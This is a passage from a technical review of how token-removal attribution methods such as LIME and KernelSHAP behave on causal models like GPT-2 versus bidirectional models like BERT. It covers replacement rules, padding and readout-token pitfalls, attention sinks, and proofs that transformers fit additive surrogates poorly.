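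They also ran a statistical test comparing the model's internal vectors for masked texts with those for validation data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the test flagged masked texts as out-of-distribution on many tasks. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, was a partial exception, and they suspect its 7,542 training examples were too few for RoBERTa to forget the mask token completely. Masked pretraining may still give BERT and RoBERTa an initial advantage over GPT-2, but this experiment did not include a causal model.

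### Why unfamiliar inputs distort the scores

A common objection to inputs with replaced tokens is that either the missing information or the strangeness of the input could have caused a fall in accuracy. Hase and colleagues consider this objection too weak. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the tokens clearly caused the change in output. Their own objection is about what determines the new output.

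Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask token, so every explanation compares the model's output for a word with the same baseline output. No training example constrained that baseline. It depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings, and another random seed could produce different scores for the same words. They call such explanations "socially misaligned" because people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data.

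They then compared five replacement rules on BERT and RoBERTa, training each model ten times on each of two datasets. SNLI contains sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and SST-2 contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the loss of accuracy. Because the proportions removed were the same for every rule, they treated a larger loss as a sign that the inputs were further out of distribution.

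Replacing removed tokens with mask tokens and hiding them from attention were the two best rules. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.61 percentage points for BERT and 5.48 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, the margins were up to 2.42 points for BERT and 4.72 for RoBERTa. BERT did up to 10.45 points worse on SST-2 when token vectors were replaced with zeros than with mask tokens. Using words proposed by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule.

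That last result is weaker evidence against the language-model rule than it appears. According to the supplement, the other rules used a majority vote over ten random sets of removed tokens per text, while the language-model rule used only one set because it was so slow. Voting reduces the effect of unlucky removals. The language model's proposed words can also change what a text says, and a classifier that correctly labels the new text is then counted as wrong.

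The success of hidden attention matters more for comparing architectures. Hidden attention did about as well as the mask token even though pretraining did not include blocked tokens in mid-sentence, so familiarity with the mask token cannot be the only reason a replacement works. GPT-2 can also use hidden attention, but Hase and colleagues did not test a causal model, so their ranking of the rules may not hold for one.

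### Training the classifier on incomplete texts

Both groups propose to remedy this by including incomplete texts in fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each training example, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens left in place. Madsen and colleagues mask tokens in half the texts in each training batch, drawing the proportion masked in each text uniformly between 0% and 100%.

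Training a model on inputs with tokens removed reduces its accuracy only slightly. Hase and colleagues report an average loss of about 0.7 points across six datasets. Madsen and colleagues found no average loss across 16 datasets, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on two synthetic tasks.

The benefit is much larger. In BERT models trained on SNLI, the extra copies improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points, removed nearly all the differences between replacement rules, and made even deletion acceptable. In the RoBERTa experiments, masked texts consistently passed the statistical test only after the new training, apart from a few datasets at 100% masking.

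It is harder to establish whether the attributions become more faithful. Madsen and colleagues compared nine sets of scores by masking the highest-scoring tokens first and measuring how much faster performance fell than with random masking. The nine did not include LIME or KernelSHAP. On SST-2, removing one token at a time scored 51.6, against 31.8 for integrated gradients, a method based on the model's internal derivatives. On a synthetic question-answering task, both scored about 40. Madsen and colleagues did not compare faithfulness with and without the new training, because they consider the measure invalid for a model that has not learned to handle masks.

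Hase and colleagues measured how far a model's confidence fell after they removed the tokens that LIME ranked highest, where a larger fall counts as better. Training on incomplete texts reduced the fall from 82.2 to 75.3 on SNLI and from 52.0 to 36.3 on BoolQ. They think strange inputs had made it too easy to push the original model's confidence to an extreme, and they do not conclude that LIME got worse. Comparing BERT and GPT-2 on a deletion test can be misleading for the same reason, since a difference could reflect how each model reacts to gaps.

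Madsen and colleagues caution that their method does not directly apply to causal models because it relies on RoBERTa's existing mask token. They suggest adding mask tokens to a causal model's input while keeping its usual training objective, or telling an instruction-following model in the prompt that some content is redacted. Vafa and colleagues had already trained causal models to handle hidden tokens, using a method that Hase and colleagues describe as equivalent to their own with hidden attention. A GPT-2 classifier could be fine-tuned in the same way as BERT, since neither deletion nor hidden attention requires a mask token. However, further training changes a model already in use, so the attribution describes the new version.

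### Replacement rules on causal models

Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SyntaxShap*, compared two replacement rules on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a larger causal model. SyntaxShap is a variant of SHAP that uses a sentence's grammatical structure to choose coalitions. For each of seven methods, they kept the highest-ranked tokens and either hid the others from attention or replaced them with random tokens. They then measured how much the next-word prediction changed.

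The choice of replacement rule made little difference on Mistral 7B. On GPT-2, random tokens made the explanations appear slightly less faithful, but the methods ranked in the same order under both rules. This is some evidence that the ranking does not depend on the rule, though the sentences had only 5 to 15 tokens. Amara and colleagues varied the rule only when testing the scores, not when computing them, so the experiment does not show how GPT-2's scores would change if LIME or KernelSHAP used a different rule.

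Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, avoid the missing mask token by borrowing words from RoBERTa. Their method explains a causal model's prediction of the next token as follows:

1. Give every token in the context a random score.
2. Select 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with words that RoBERTa predicts.
3. Measure $\Delta p$, the fall in the probability of the original next token.
4. Add $\ln\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ to the running score of each replaced token and subtract it from the others. If the probability falls by 0.4, the change is 0.85.
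5. Convert the running scores into positive scores that sum to one.
6. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. Stop if the original next token is still among the model's top three predictions; otherwise return to step 2.

Zhao and Shan average three such runs. ReAGent alters the input many times, like LIME, but fits no additive surrogate.

The ReAGent paper tested its method on two sizes of GPT-2, GPT-J and three sizes of OPT, all causal models with between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. One measure blanks out parts of the token vectors in proportion to the tokens' scores and records how much the model's predictions change. The result is a logarithm relative to random scores, so zero means no better than chance. ReAGent averaged 5.40 on a task with one expected word, 4.50 on questions about short stories and 1.98 on biographies. LIME averaged 0.41, 0.25 and 1.91.

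According to the abstract, ReAGent is consistently more faithful, but the detailed results are more mixed. On biographies, LIME beat ReAGent on both GPT-2 models, by 3.58 to 1.11 on the smaller and 5.79 to 2.93 on the larger. The faithfulness test also has a replacement problem, because it uses partly blanked vectors and none of these models was trained on them.

Averaged over the three tasks, LIME scored 2.27, 3.47 and 2.09 on the GPT-type models, but 0.22, −1.43 and −1.48 on the OPT models. All six models are causal and predict the next token, so neither the causal mask nor the lack of masked pretraining can explain the gap.

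An additional experiment by Zhao and Shan casts doubt on the need for plausible replacements. When they used random tokens instead of RoBERTa's proposals, the same measure improved on all six models, for example from 2.27 to 5.58 on the smaller GPT-2. On a second measure, which tests whether the important tokens are enough to preserve the prediction, random tokens did better on four of the six models, mostly by small margins. RoBERTa's main advantage was speed. Its runs took 108 to 364 steps on average, compared with 3,126 to 4,878 with random tokens. The extra steps may have improved the scores, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the replacement.

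### Should training decide which alterations count?

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) formally define an attribution as faithful only if it meets two conditions. "Agreement" means that the scores predict the effect of altering the input to within a chosen tolerance. "Validity" means that the model's training included such alterations or explicitly prepared the model for them. They argue that common replacements used with SHAP, such as zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks, do not meet the validity condition.

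By this standard, the scores for an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT are suspect, like those for GPT-2, because pretraining on texts with a few masks does not prepare a classifier for a text that is mostly masked. Validity alone is also not enough. In the original worked example, the KernelSHAP surrogate's prediction for "very good" is 1.92 too low, so the scores would fail the agreement condition for any tolerance below 1.92 even if training had included every partial copy.

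The requirement may be too strict as a yes-or-no rule, since hidden attention worked well on BERT without any special training and familiarity is a matter of degree. Still, under this requirement the problem lies in the training, not in the direction of attention. Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built at Guide Labs, combines a form of causal attention with a mask token. It processes text in blocks, does not attend to later blocks, and learns to restore masked tokens at every masking rate from 0% to 100%. The evidence for its benefits comes from its developers, but the design shows that a model can have causal attention and still train on the gaps that an attribution method creates.

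## How a removed token's effect reaches the output under causal and bidirectional attention

Suppose a causal and a bidirectional classifier process "Acting was not very good", with one token per word. Someone then replaces "not" with "really". The table lists the tokens whose vectors can change at each stage.

| Stage | Causal model | Bidirectional model |
|---|---|---|
| Input vectors | third token | third token |
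| After the first layer | third, fourth and fifth | all five, and [CLS] |
| After every later layer | third, fourth and fifth | all five, and [CLS] |

In the causal model, the vectors for "acting" and "was" don't change. The output still can, because the classifier uses the vector for "good", which comes after the replaced word. In the bidirectional model, the vector for "acting" can incorporate the negation in the first layer and pass it to [CLS] in the second. The causal mask blocks that route, but every token can still affect the output, since each one either precedes the readout token or is the readout token.

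Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, derive an upper limit on how strongly one token's final vector can respond to a small change in another token's input vector. For a change in token $i$ and a readout token $r$ after $L$ layers, it is

$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_r^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}}\right\|\le C^L\sum_{i\to k_1\to\cdots\to r}\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1 i}\,\bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(L)}_{r k_{L-1}}$$

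The sum runs over all routes from $i$ to $r$ that visit one token per layer. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight for one step of the route, summed over the layer's attention heads, plus an extra term when a token passes on its own vector. $C$ limits how much any layer can magnify a change. In a causal model, a route can only stay at the same token or move to a later one, so earlier tokens have more routes to the end of the text than later ones.

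In the second layer of a two-layer causal model with equal attention weights, "good" gives a fifth of its attention to each of the five tokens. All five positions carry information from "Acting", so its combined weight is $\frac15(1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\frac15)=0.46$. Only the last position carries information from "good", so its weight is $\frac15\cdot\frac15=0.04$. The weights for "was", "not" and "very" are 0.26, 0.16 and 0.09. In a bidirectional model, all five weights would be 0.20. This calculation leaves out the input vector that each layer adds back to its output, which favours "good", and trained models don't spread their attention evenly. The weights therefore show a tendency of the causal mask, not the scores that LIME or KernelSHAP would give.

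Replacing a word inside the text is the simplest case. Removal can also delete the readout token, shift the remaining tokens to new positions, or change the text's first token. These effects can differ between GPT-2 and BERT.

### Losing the readout token

In BERT, [CLS] is not part of the review, and attribution software normally leaves it in place. LIME, for example, deletes words before the tokenizer adds [CLS]. GPT-2's readout token is the last token of the text, an ordinary word or punctuation mark, so it may be missing from a coalition. For a text of 20 distinct words, copies without the last word hold about 31% of the total weight in LIME and half in KernelSHAP.

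The effect of removing the final token, "good", depends on the replacement rule. If the software deletes it, GPT-2 classifies the review from the vector for "very". That vector is the same whether or not "good" follows, so the new output is the same one the classifier would return at "very" in the intact text. However, fine-tuning trained the classifier on final tokens, and few reviews end in "very".

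If the software replaces "good" with "...", the classifier predicts the class from the vector for the three dots. Hiding "good" from attention stops other tokens from attending to it, but a classifier that still reads from that position receives the word's own vector. To remove the word's effect, the software would also have to move the readout to "very".

The last token's score therefore combines the effect of losing a word with the effect of changing the position used for the prediction. A final full stop carries little information about a film, but if nearly every training review ended in one, removing it could still lower the model's confidence. The score would correctly measure the effect of the removal, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence about the review's content. LIME's default word splitting avoids this case because it does not treat punctuation as a feature and leaves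 the full stop in place, whereas a version that removes the model's own tokens does not avoid it.

This argument is based on the design of the two classifiers and does not include a measurement of how much the scores change. It also fits poorly with the GPT-2 results of Leemann and colleagues, because losing the readout token should harm KernelSHAP at least as much as LIME. A simple test would keep the last token in every copy and compare the other tokens' scores with those from ordinary sampling.

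### Padding and the search for the last real token

Many researchers run these models with Hugging Face's software library. According to its *GPT-2* documentation, the classifier uses the last non-padding token in each row. If the configuration defines no padding token, which is the default for GPT-2, it uses the last value in the row. It does the same when a user supplies vectors instead of token numbers, because it can't detect padding in them.

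If a padding token is defined, the current rule picks the last real token even when there is padding inside the text. In "Acting (padding) not very good", that token is still "good". In "Acting was not very (padding)", it is "very", as it would be if the final word were deleted. Without a defined padding token, the classifier would use the padding's own vector in the second example. For GPT-2, that would usually be the vector of the end-of-document token.

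*Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* (Sun) describes an older rule that found the readout token's index by counting the non-padding tokens and subtracting one. Indices start at zero, so this works if all the padding comes after the text. With padding in front, the classifier used a token before the last one and returned wrong results without an error message.

Replacing a removed token with padding would cause the same fault. "Acting (padding) not very good" has four real tokens, so the old rule picks index 3, which is "very". The causal mask prevents "very" from attending to "good", so removing "was" also removes the effect of "good" from the output, and the score for "was" includes both effects. If three earlier tokens are missing, the classifier reads three places too early. BERT does not have this fault because [CLS] is always at index 0.

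In early 2025, Rocketknight1 changed how all the library's sequence classifiers find the last real token (*Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models*). Sun later found the old rule still in use in BioGPT, a causal model for biomedical text, and called it the last such case. The wrong index is documented, but its effect on attributions is inferred from the rule. By default, LIME and SHAP don't replace removed tokens with padding, so the fault is relevant only to studies in which researchers chose to do so. For older GPT-2 studies that used padding this way, the library version matters.

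### Shifted positions

Deleting "was" moves "not" from position 3 to position 2, and "very" and "good" also move one position earlier. GPT-2 and BERT add a learned vector for each absolute position to the token's own vector, so the input vectors of all three words change before the first attention layer. In the trace at the start of this section, only one input vector changed, because the replacement kept every word in its place.

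T5 and Llama use relative position encodings, which represent the distance between two tokens. After the deletion, "not" and "good" are still two places apart. Only distances across the gap, such as the one between "acting" and "good", shrink. The deletion therefore changes less of the position information, although the shorter distances can still affect how strongly words on opposite sides of the gap attend to each other.

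Both causal and bidirectional models can use either kind of position encoding. BERT (bidirectional) and GPT-2 (causal) use absolute positions, while T5's encoder (bidirectional) and Llama (causal) use relative ones. BERT's [CLS] token stays at the front after every deletion, whereas GPT-2's readout token moves closer to the front each time. The effect of this shift may well be small, because fine-tuning includes reviews of many lengths and the classifier has already learned to classify from readout tokens at many positions.

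The claim that the position shift is harmful is also untested. Testing it would be easy because Hugging Face's GPT-2 accepts explicit position numbers. A researcher could delete "was", number the remaining words 1, 3, 4 and 5, and compare the output with that from ordinary deletion. The gap in the numbering would be unlike the model's training data, but a large difference between the two outputs would show that positions matter.

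Deleting the first word of a text and the space after it can also turn the next word into a different token, because GPT-2's tokenizer treats the space before a word as part of the token. For example, "Hello" at the start of a text and "Hello" after a space have different token IDs. RoBERTa uses the same encoding, so this problem doesn't depend on the direction of attention either.

### The first token and the attention sink

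Many causal models direct a large share of their attention to the first token regardless of its meaning, which makes it what researchers call an attention sink. In a typical prompt for the largest Llama 3.1 model, Barbero and colleagues found almost 80% of the attention on the token that marks the start of the text. If a removal disrupts the sink, it could change every later token's vector and give the first word a large score that has little to do with its meaning.

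The causal mask makes the first token a natural attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that no other token can affect the first token's vector, while every later token can attend to it. Barbero and colleagues argue that models use the first token to slow the mixing of information between tokens. Attention weights must sum to one, even when an attention step has nothing useful to contribute. Placing the weight on a token with a small value vector then has little effect on the result.

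*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens. A token can therefore receive more than half the attention and contribute almost nothing, which is one reason attention weights make poor attributions. If LIME or KernelSHAP gives such a token a score near zero, that score may be right.

Whether removing the first word destroys the attention sink depends on what creates the sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) tested this on the smallest GPT-2. The study used 300 film-review sentences, mathematics problems and programs, each cut to 40 tokens, and measured attention from tokens in the second half to the first position in layers 4 to 11.

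| Change to the model or input | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's own vector set to zero | 0.561 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 |
| Constant part of every query set to zero | 0.251 |

The attention sink depends on the position and hardly at all on the word there. In their account, the first layer gives the vector at position 1 a few extremely large values. Each GPT-2 query includes a learned constant that matches the key computed from those values, so every later token gets a high match score with the first position, regardless of the text.

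Deleting "acting" moves "was" to position 1, where it should become the new sink, while replacing "acting" with "..." should leave the sink at position 1. Ran-Milo and colleagues did not test either removal, but their results give little reason to think that deleting or replacing the first word disturbs GPT-2's whole computation.

Hidden attention is more worrying because it leaves the first token in position but stops later tokens from attending to it. On average, later tokens give the first token 56% of their attention, so hiding it would scale the remaining 44% up to 100%. A weight of 0.05 on another token would grow to about 0.11. "Was" would still be at position 2, so GPT-2's mechanism gives no reason to expect it to become the new sink. Hidden attention was among the best replacement rules for BERT and RoBERTa, but this problem is a reason to test it on GPT-2 before assuming it works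 as well there. Keeping the first position visible, or putting a permanent start token before the text, might avoid the problem, although GPT-2's software adds no start token by default.

Other causal models rely on the start token itself. Barbero and colleagues trained small Llama-style models with 120 million parameters. When a start token had occupied the first position throughout training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the typical probability given to the correct next token fell from about 7% to 0.05%. The share of attention averages with a strong sink fell from 90.84% to 0.05%. In a model trained without a fixed start token, leaving out the start token raised the loss only from 2.69 to 2.70, and the sink formed at the first ordinary token instead.

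If a model depends on its start token, the software should treat that token like [CLS], keeping it in every copy and giving it no score. The loss figures measure next-word prediction, so they don't show how a classifier's attributions would change, but a model that can hardly predict text without its start token is unlikely to give meaningful outputs for copies that lack it.

Removing a sink can also increase the effect of other changes to the text. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in the input to Gemma 7B, a causal model from Google, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they had removed the start token. If LIME or KernelSHAP treated that token as removable, its presence would affect the apparent importance of every other word.

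Sinks also vary among causal models. In the same researchers' experiments, models trained on sequences of only 128 tokens developed almost none, while longer training sequences produced more. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the share of very strong sinks rose from 46% in the smallest to 78% in the largest. Barbero and colleagues also point to earlier findings of a similar "no-op" pattern in BERT. Researchers have measured the sinks and the damage from losing a required start token, but the claim that these effects worsen LIME or KernelSHAP scores on causal models is still an inference.

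### Using intermediate predictions as extra queries

The causal mask can also help attribution, because it lets Progressive Inference use a classifier's intermediate predictions as extra queries. Each intermediate prediction is exactly what the classifier would output if the later tokens were deleted. Kariyappa and colleagues treat these predictions as approximations because they define a missing token as one replaced by a mask, which in their experiments is the string "...". An ordinary KernelSHAP query that keeps only the first two words would process "Acting was ... ... ..." and read the class from the last set of dots, whereas the intermediate prediction is read from "was". The two predictions can differ, and both are read at a token unlike those that usually end a review.

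A single pass over the intact text gives only coalitions made of the first few tokens. The multi-pass version gets a wider variety by replacing some tokens before each pass. Suppose the sampled coalition contains "acting" and "not". The software replaces "was" but leaves "very" and "good" in place, because they come after the last sampled token and can't affect the earlier predictions. One pass then gives outputs for four coalitions:

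1. "acting"
2. "acting" and "not"
3. "acting", "not" and "very"
4. "acting", "not", "very" and "good"

If the software had also replaced "very" and "good", the pass would have given only the first two coalitions. The method discards duplicate coalitions within a pass, then combines the rest from all passes in KernelSHAP's regression. After the sampling probabilities are optimised, weights in the regression correct any remaining mismatch with KernelSHAP's weighting. Coalitions from one pass still overlap heavily, so they carry less information than the same number of independent queries.

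Kariyappa and colleagues tested the method on 500 randomly chosen examples from each of seven datasets. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 2 classifiers or used existing ones. KernelSHAP and the multi-pass method were each limited to $2n$ passes, where $n$ is the number of words or sentences to score. For the activation test, they started with a fully masked text and restored its words or sentences from highest score to lowest. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the probability of the correct class as the text is restored, and higher is better.

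| Dataset | Model | Features | Random order | KernelSHAP | Single pass | Multi-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | GPT-2, 124M | Sentences | 0.855 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.970 |
| SST-2 | GPT-2, 355M | Words | 0.756 | 0.899 | 0.840 | 0.946 |
| Twitter sentiment | GPT-2, 124M | Words | 0.583 | 0.816 | 0.747 | 0.887 |
| Twitter emotion | GPT-2, 124M | Words | 0.624 | 0.871 | 0.869 | 0.929 |
| TrueTeacher | GPT-2, 1.5B | Sentences | 0.699 | 0.811 | 0.879 | 0.921 |
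| AG News | Llama 2, 7B | Words | 0.763 | 0.778 | 0.817 | 0.867 |
| Twitter finance | Llama 2, 7B | Words | 0.763 | 0.821 | 0.814 | 0.847 |

On IMDB's film reviews, KernelSHAP scores well above random order, and the multi-pass method scores only 0.011 higher than KernelSHAP. On AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic, KernelSHAP scores 0.778 ± 0.021 and random order 0.763 ± 0.022 (95% confidence intervals), so there is little evidence that KernelSHAP's ranking was informative. The multi-pass method reaches 0.867 ± 0.019 with the same number of passes.

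A reverse test supports the same conclusion. It restored the lowest-scoring parts first, so lower values are better. On AG News, the multi-pass method scored 0.596, compared with 0.734 for KernelSHAP and 0.758 for random order.

The small budget probably contributed to KernelSHAP's weak result. For a 40-word news item, $2n$ passes give the regression only 80 outputs from which to estimate 40 scores, whereas LIME's text explainer draws 5,000 by default. The multi-pass method also makes 80 passes but gets up to 40 predictions from each. These extra predictions seem to account for most of its gain, because optimising the sampling made little difference. On IMDB, the optimised version scored 0.9697 and sampling directly by KernelSHAP's weighting scored 0.9696. On AG News, direct sampling did slightly better, at 0.876.

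Kariyappa and colleagues also compared their scores with those from KernelSHAP with $16n$ queries and found them similar on most datasets. This suggests that KernelSHAP with $2n$ queries suffered from sampling error and that more queries would have brought it closer to the multi-pass result. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the multi-pass method also changes the token from which the class is read. An activation test of KernelSHAP with $16n$ queries would be more direct.

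A study with too small a budget could therefore wrongly attribute KernelSHAP's failure to the causal model. On AG News, even ranking the words by last-layer attention scored 0.855, so a useful order existed that KernelSHAP didn't find. KernelSHAP beat random order by 0.10 to 0.25 on the five GPT-2 datasets, but by only 0.015 and 0.058 on the two Llama 2 datasets. All seven classifiers are causal, so the mask alone can't explain that spread. The models also differ in size, task and number of features.

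The experiment included no bidirectional model. KernelSHAP might also do badly on BERT with 80 queries per AG News text, or it might need fewer queries for BERT than for Llama 2. These two outcomes would have opposite implications for the role of architecture. Running KernelSHAP on both kinds of model, on the same texts and at both $2n$ and $16n$, would help distinguish them.

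## Why a sum of token scores fits neither kind of transformer exactly

LIME and KernelSHAP approximate a model's output by adding up token scores, so their accuracy is limited by how closely the model behaves like a sum. Leemann and colleagues proved that, under one simplifying assumption, no transformer classifier, causal or bidirectional, behaves like a sum on all texts unless it ignores everything after the first token.

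### The proof with a repeated word

Suppose an additive model has a constant of zero and gives the word "perfect" a weight of 1.5. Its log odds are then 1.5 for a text with one copy of the word, 3.0 for two copies and 4.5 for three. A transformer without position information returns the same output for all three texts.

In a text of $k$ copies, every copy has the same input vector and therefore the same query, key and value. The match scores are all equal, so each copy gets an attention weight of $1/k$, and the attention step returns

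$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,v=v$$

where $v$ is the value vector of "perfect". The number of copies cancels out. The readout token's own vector is also the same in every text, so the first layer's output cannot depend on $k$. Each position then passes an identical vector to the second layer, where the same argument applies, and so on up to the classifier.

A causal mask makes no difference here, because the second copy's attention averages over two copies and the third's over three, and both averages equal $v$. The theorem also covers additive models in which a word's weight depends on its position. Such a model could give "perfect" a weight of 1.5 in the first position and 0.5 in the second, but its output for one copy would still have to differ from its output for two.

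*Transformers need glasses!* (2024) contains a similar proof about counting. Without position encodings or a causal mask, attention preserves only the proportions of the tokens, so a model cannot distinguish "10" from "1100". A model with a causal mask can distinguish them. If each position averages itself and all earlier positions with equal weights, the shares of ones are 1 and 1/2 for "10", and 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2 for "1100". A second layer that averages these shares at the last position gets 0.75 for "10" and 0.79 for "1100".

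*Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) reviews the related finding that causal models with several layers can work without explicit position encodings. So in ordinary text, the mask gives a causal model some information about length that a bidirectional model without position embeddings lacks. Leemann and colleagues' proof applies to both kinds of model because it uses texts that repeat a single token.

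### Position embeddings and the [CLS] token

GPT-2 and BERT add position vectors to their inputs, so two copies of "perfect" have different input vectors and the proof does not apply directly. Leemann and colleagues accept that a real model could in theory use positions to tell the texts apart, but they argue that the small network after the attention step would then have to undo the division by $k$ for every possible input. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a limit of 1,024 positions, there are about $30{,}000^{1024}$ possible texts, whereas a network of BERT's size can represent only tens of millions of input-output pairs, up to a constant factor. They conclude that the position vectors can be neglected.

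This reply is much weaker than the proof. A network can follow a rule without storing a separate answer for each text, and an additive model handles all of those texts with 30,000 weights. To imitate it, a transformer only has to multiply the average weight of the tokens by the length of the text.

Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues studied the related task of counting how often a token occurs in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024). They point out that even a position embedding that only marks the last token removes the obstacle, leaving a problem of arithmetic. In one of their constructions, attention outputs $1/c$ for a token that occurs $c$ times, and the network after it must turn this back into $c$. For this to be accurate on texts of up to $n$ tokens, the network's width must grow in proportion to $n$, which is substantial but far slower than exponential growth.

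The proof has another gap for BERT, because a text that starts with [CLS] never consists of one repeated token. With equal match scores, [CLS] gives half its attention to "perfect" when there is one copy, two thirds when there are two and three quarters when there are three, so the attention-weighted average changes with the number of copies. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) similarly uses an added start token to carry a count. Leemann and colleagues treat [CLS] as an ordinary token in their theory but include it in their experiments. GPT-2, without a start token, fits the proof's assumptions better than BERT does.

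The evidence on what transformers learn, as distinct from what they can represent, favours Leemann and colleagues. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) reports that a standard transformer failed to learn to count same-coloured cells in a grid, and suggests that this is because attention weights must sum to one. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers to count in texts of 50 tokens, and the error rose steeply on longer texts. The theorem is therefore good evidence that sums are hard for transformers to learn, but not that GPT-2 and BERT cannot represent them.

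### Training transformers on an additive rule

Leemann and colleagues tested this with a vocabulary of ten words. Each word had a fixed weight, from −1.5 for "worst" to 1.5 for "perfect", and four words, including "the", had a weight of zero. They built random texts averaging 15 words and drew each label with the probability implied by the sum of the weights. They then gave the trained models inputs with one or more copies of "perfect". The outputs of simple fully connected networks tracked the rising sum fairly well. BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 returned almost constant values, and adding layers did not help.

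A four-layer BERT, for example, gave these log odds:

| Text | Additive rule | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| worst | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0 | 0.0 |

No additive model fits the last column, even with a different weight for each position. Since a second "perfect" adds nothing to the first, an additive model would have to give "worst perfect" the same score as "worst", −2.6. Averaging the scores of the two words alone gives −0.05, which is almost exactly right.

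This test is harsher than it looks because the repeated texts are out of distribution. About 96% of the training texts had between 10 and 20 words, and one-word texts almost never occurred. Over such a narrow range of lengths, a fixed multiple of the average weight approximates the sum well, so training did little to teach the models the difference.

Leemann and colleagues also applied KernelSHAP to the repeated texts. The correct score under the rule is 1.5 per copy, but the scores for BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones, because the models' output barely changes with the number of copies. If a model returns 2.5 for any number of copies and 0 for an empty text, KernelSHAP divides the 2.5 equally among the copies, so each gets 2.5 in a text of one, 1.25 in a text of two and 0.5 in a text of five.

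These are the correct Shapley values for that model, but a scientist could not use them to discover the rule behind the data, because the model never learned it. They are also poor predictions of what happens after a removal. A score of 1.25 implies that deleting one of two copies would lower the log odds by 1.25, but the deletion would not change the output.

### Additive on all texts or near one text

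The theorem covers all possible texts, but LIME and KernelSHAP fit a sum only to altered copies of one text. A model that is not additive in general may still be close to additive on those copies.

One example is a model whose log odds are the average of its tokens' values, with 0 for an empty text. Repeating a text never changes this model's output, so it is the kind of model the theorem describes. The input has 100 tokens, ten with a value of 2 and ninety with 0.2, so the output is 0.38. The table compares two additive surrogates for this model. One scores each token by the change in output when only that token is deleted from the full text, and the other uses exact Shapley values.

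| Tokens deleted | Actual change | Prediction from single deletions | Prediction from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with value 2 | −0.016 | −0.016 | −0.089 |
| All ten with value 2 | −0.180 | −0.164 | −0.885 |

The surrogate based on single deletions is only 9% off when all ten tokens are missing. The Shapley values predict log odds of −0.505, a negative review, while the model returns 0.20. Both surrogates are sums, so additivity alone does not explain the Shapley values' error. The Shapley values also count the orders in which a token comes first and moves the output from 0 to 2. That effect is real but barely relevant to a text with 90 or more tokens left. Shapley values are well defined for any model, but their definition does not guarantee accuracy for a particular removal.

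Some of the misfit comes from deleting tokens rather than from the transformer, because the proof depends on a change in length. If the software masks tokens instead, the text keeps its 100 tokens. Masking a given token then changes the average by the same amount regardless of which others are masked, so the averaging model becomes exactly additive. Masking is unlikely to remove the misfit entirely in a real transformer, because a mask may attract more or less attention than the word it replaces.

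Published assessments of additive fits near one input differ. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes surrogates fitted to a single example, with one coefficient for each part of the input, as an effective way to model removals, but criticizes the amount of computation they require. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) see more room for improvement. They tested surrogates on 10,000 randomly masked copies of each input and measured $R^2$, which equals 1 when the surrogate predicts every output perfectly and 0 when it does no better than the average output. They call this measure faithfulness, although it measures fidelity.

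In its developers' tests on long inputs, a surrogate that includes interactions between words did up to 20% better than additive methods such as LIME and SHAP. It did better with DistilBERT, a bidirectional model, on film reviews and with Llama 3.2, a causal model, on two question-answering tasks.

Kang and colleagues illustrate such an interaction with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although neither word is positive without the other. This misfit comes from the meaning of the phrase, not from how attention divides its weight, so it should appear in any model that captures that meaning.

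### SLALOM's two scores per token

Leemann and colleagues propose a different surrogate, SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model), which imitates an attention step. Each token $i$ has a value $u_i$ and an importance $s_i$, and the predicted log odds are a weighted average of the values:

$$F=\sum_i\alpha_i u_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A token's value is the output it would produce on its own. Its importance determines how much weight that value gets when other tokens are present.

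Suppose "great" has a value of 2 and an importance of 1, while "the" has a value of 0.2 and an importance of 0. For a text with both words,

$$F=\frac{e^{1}\cdot 2+e^{0}\cdot 0.2}{e^{1}+e^{0}}=1.516$$

Removing "the" raises the output to 2, even though the value of "the" is positive. "The" has 27% of the weight and a below-average value, so it reduces the effect of "great". In general, removing a token raises the output whenever the token's value is below the current output.

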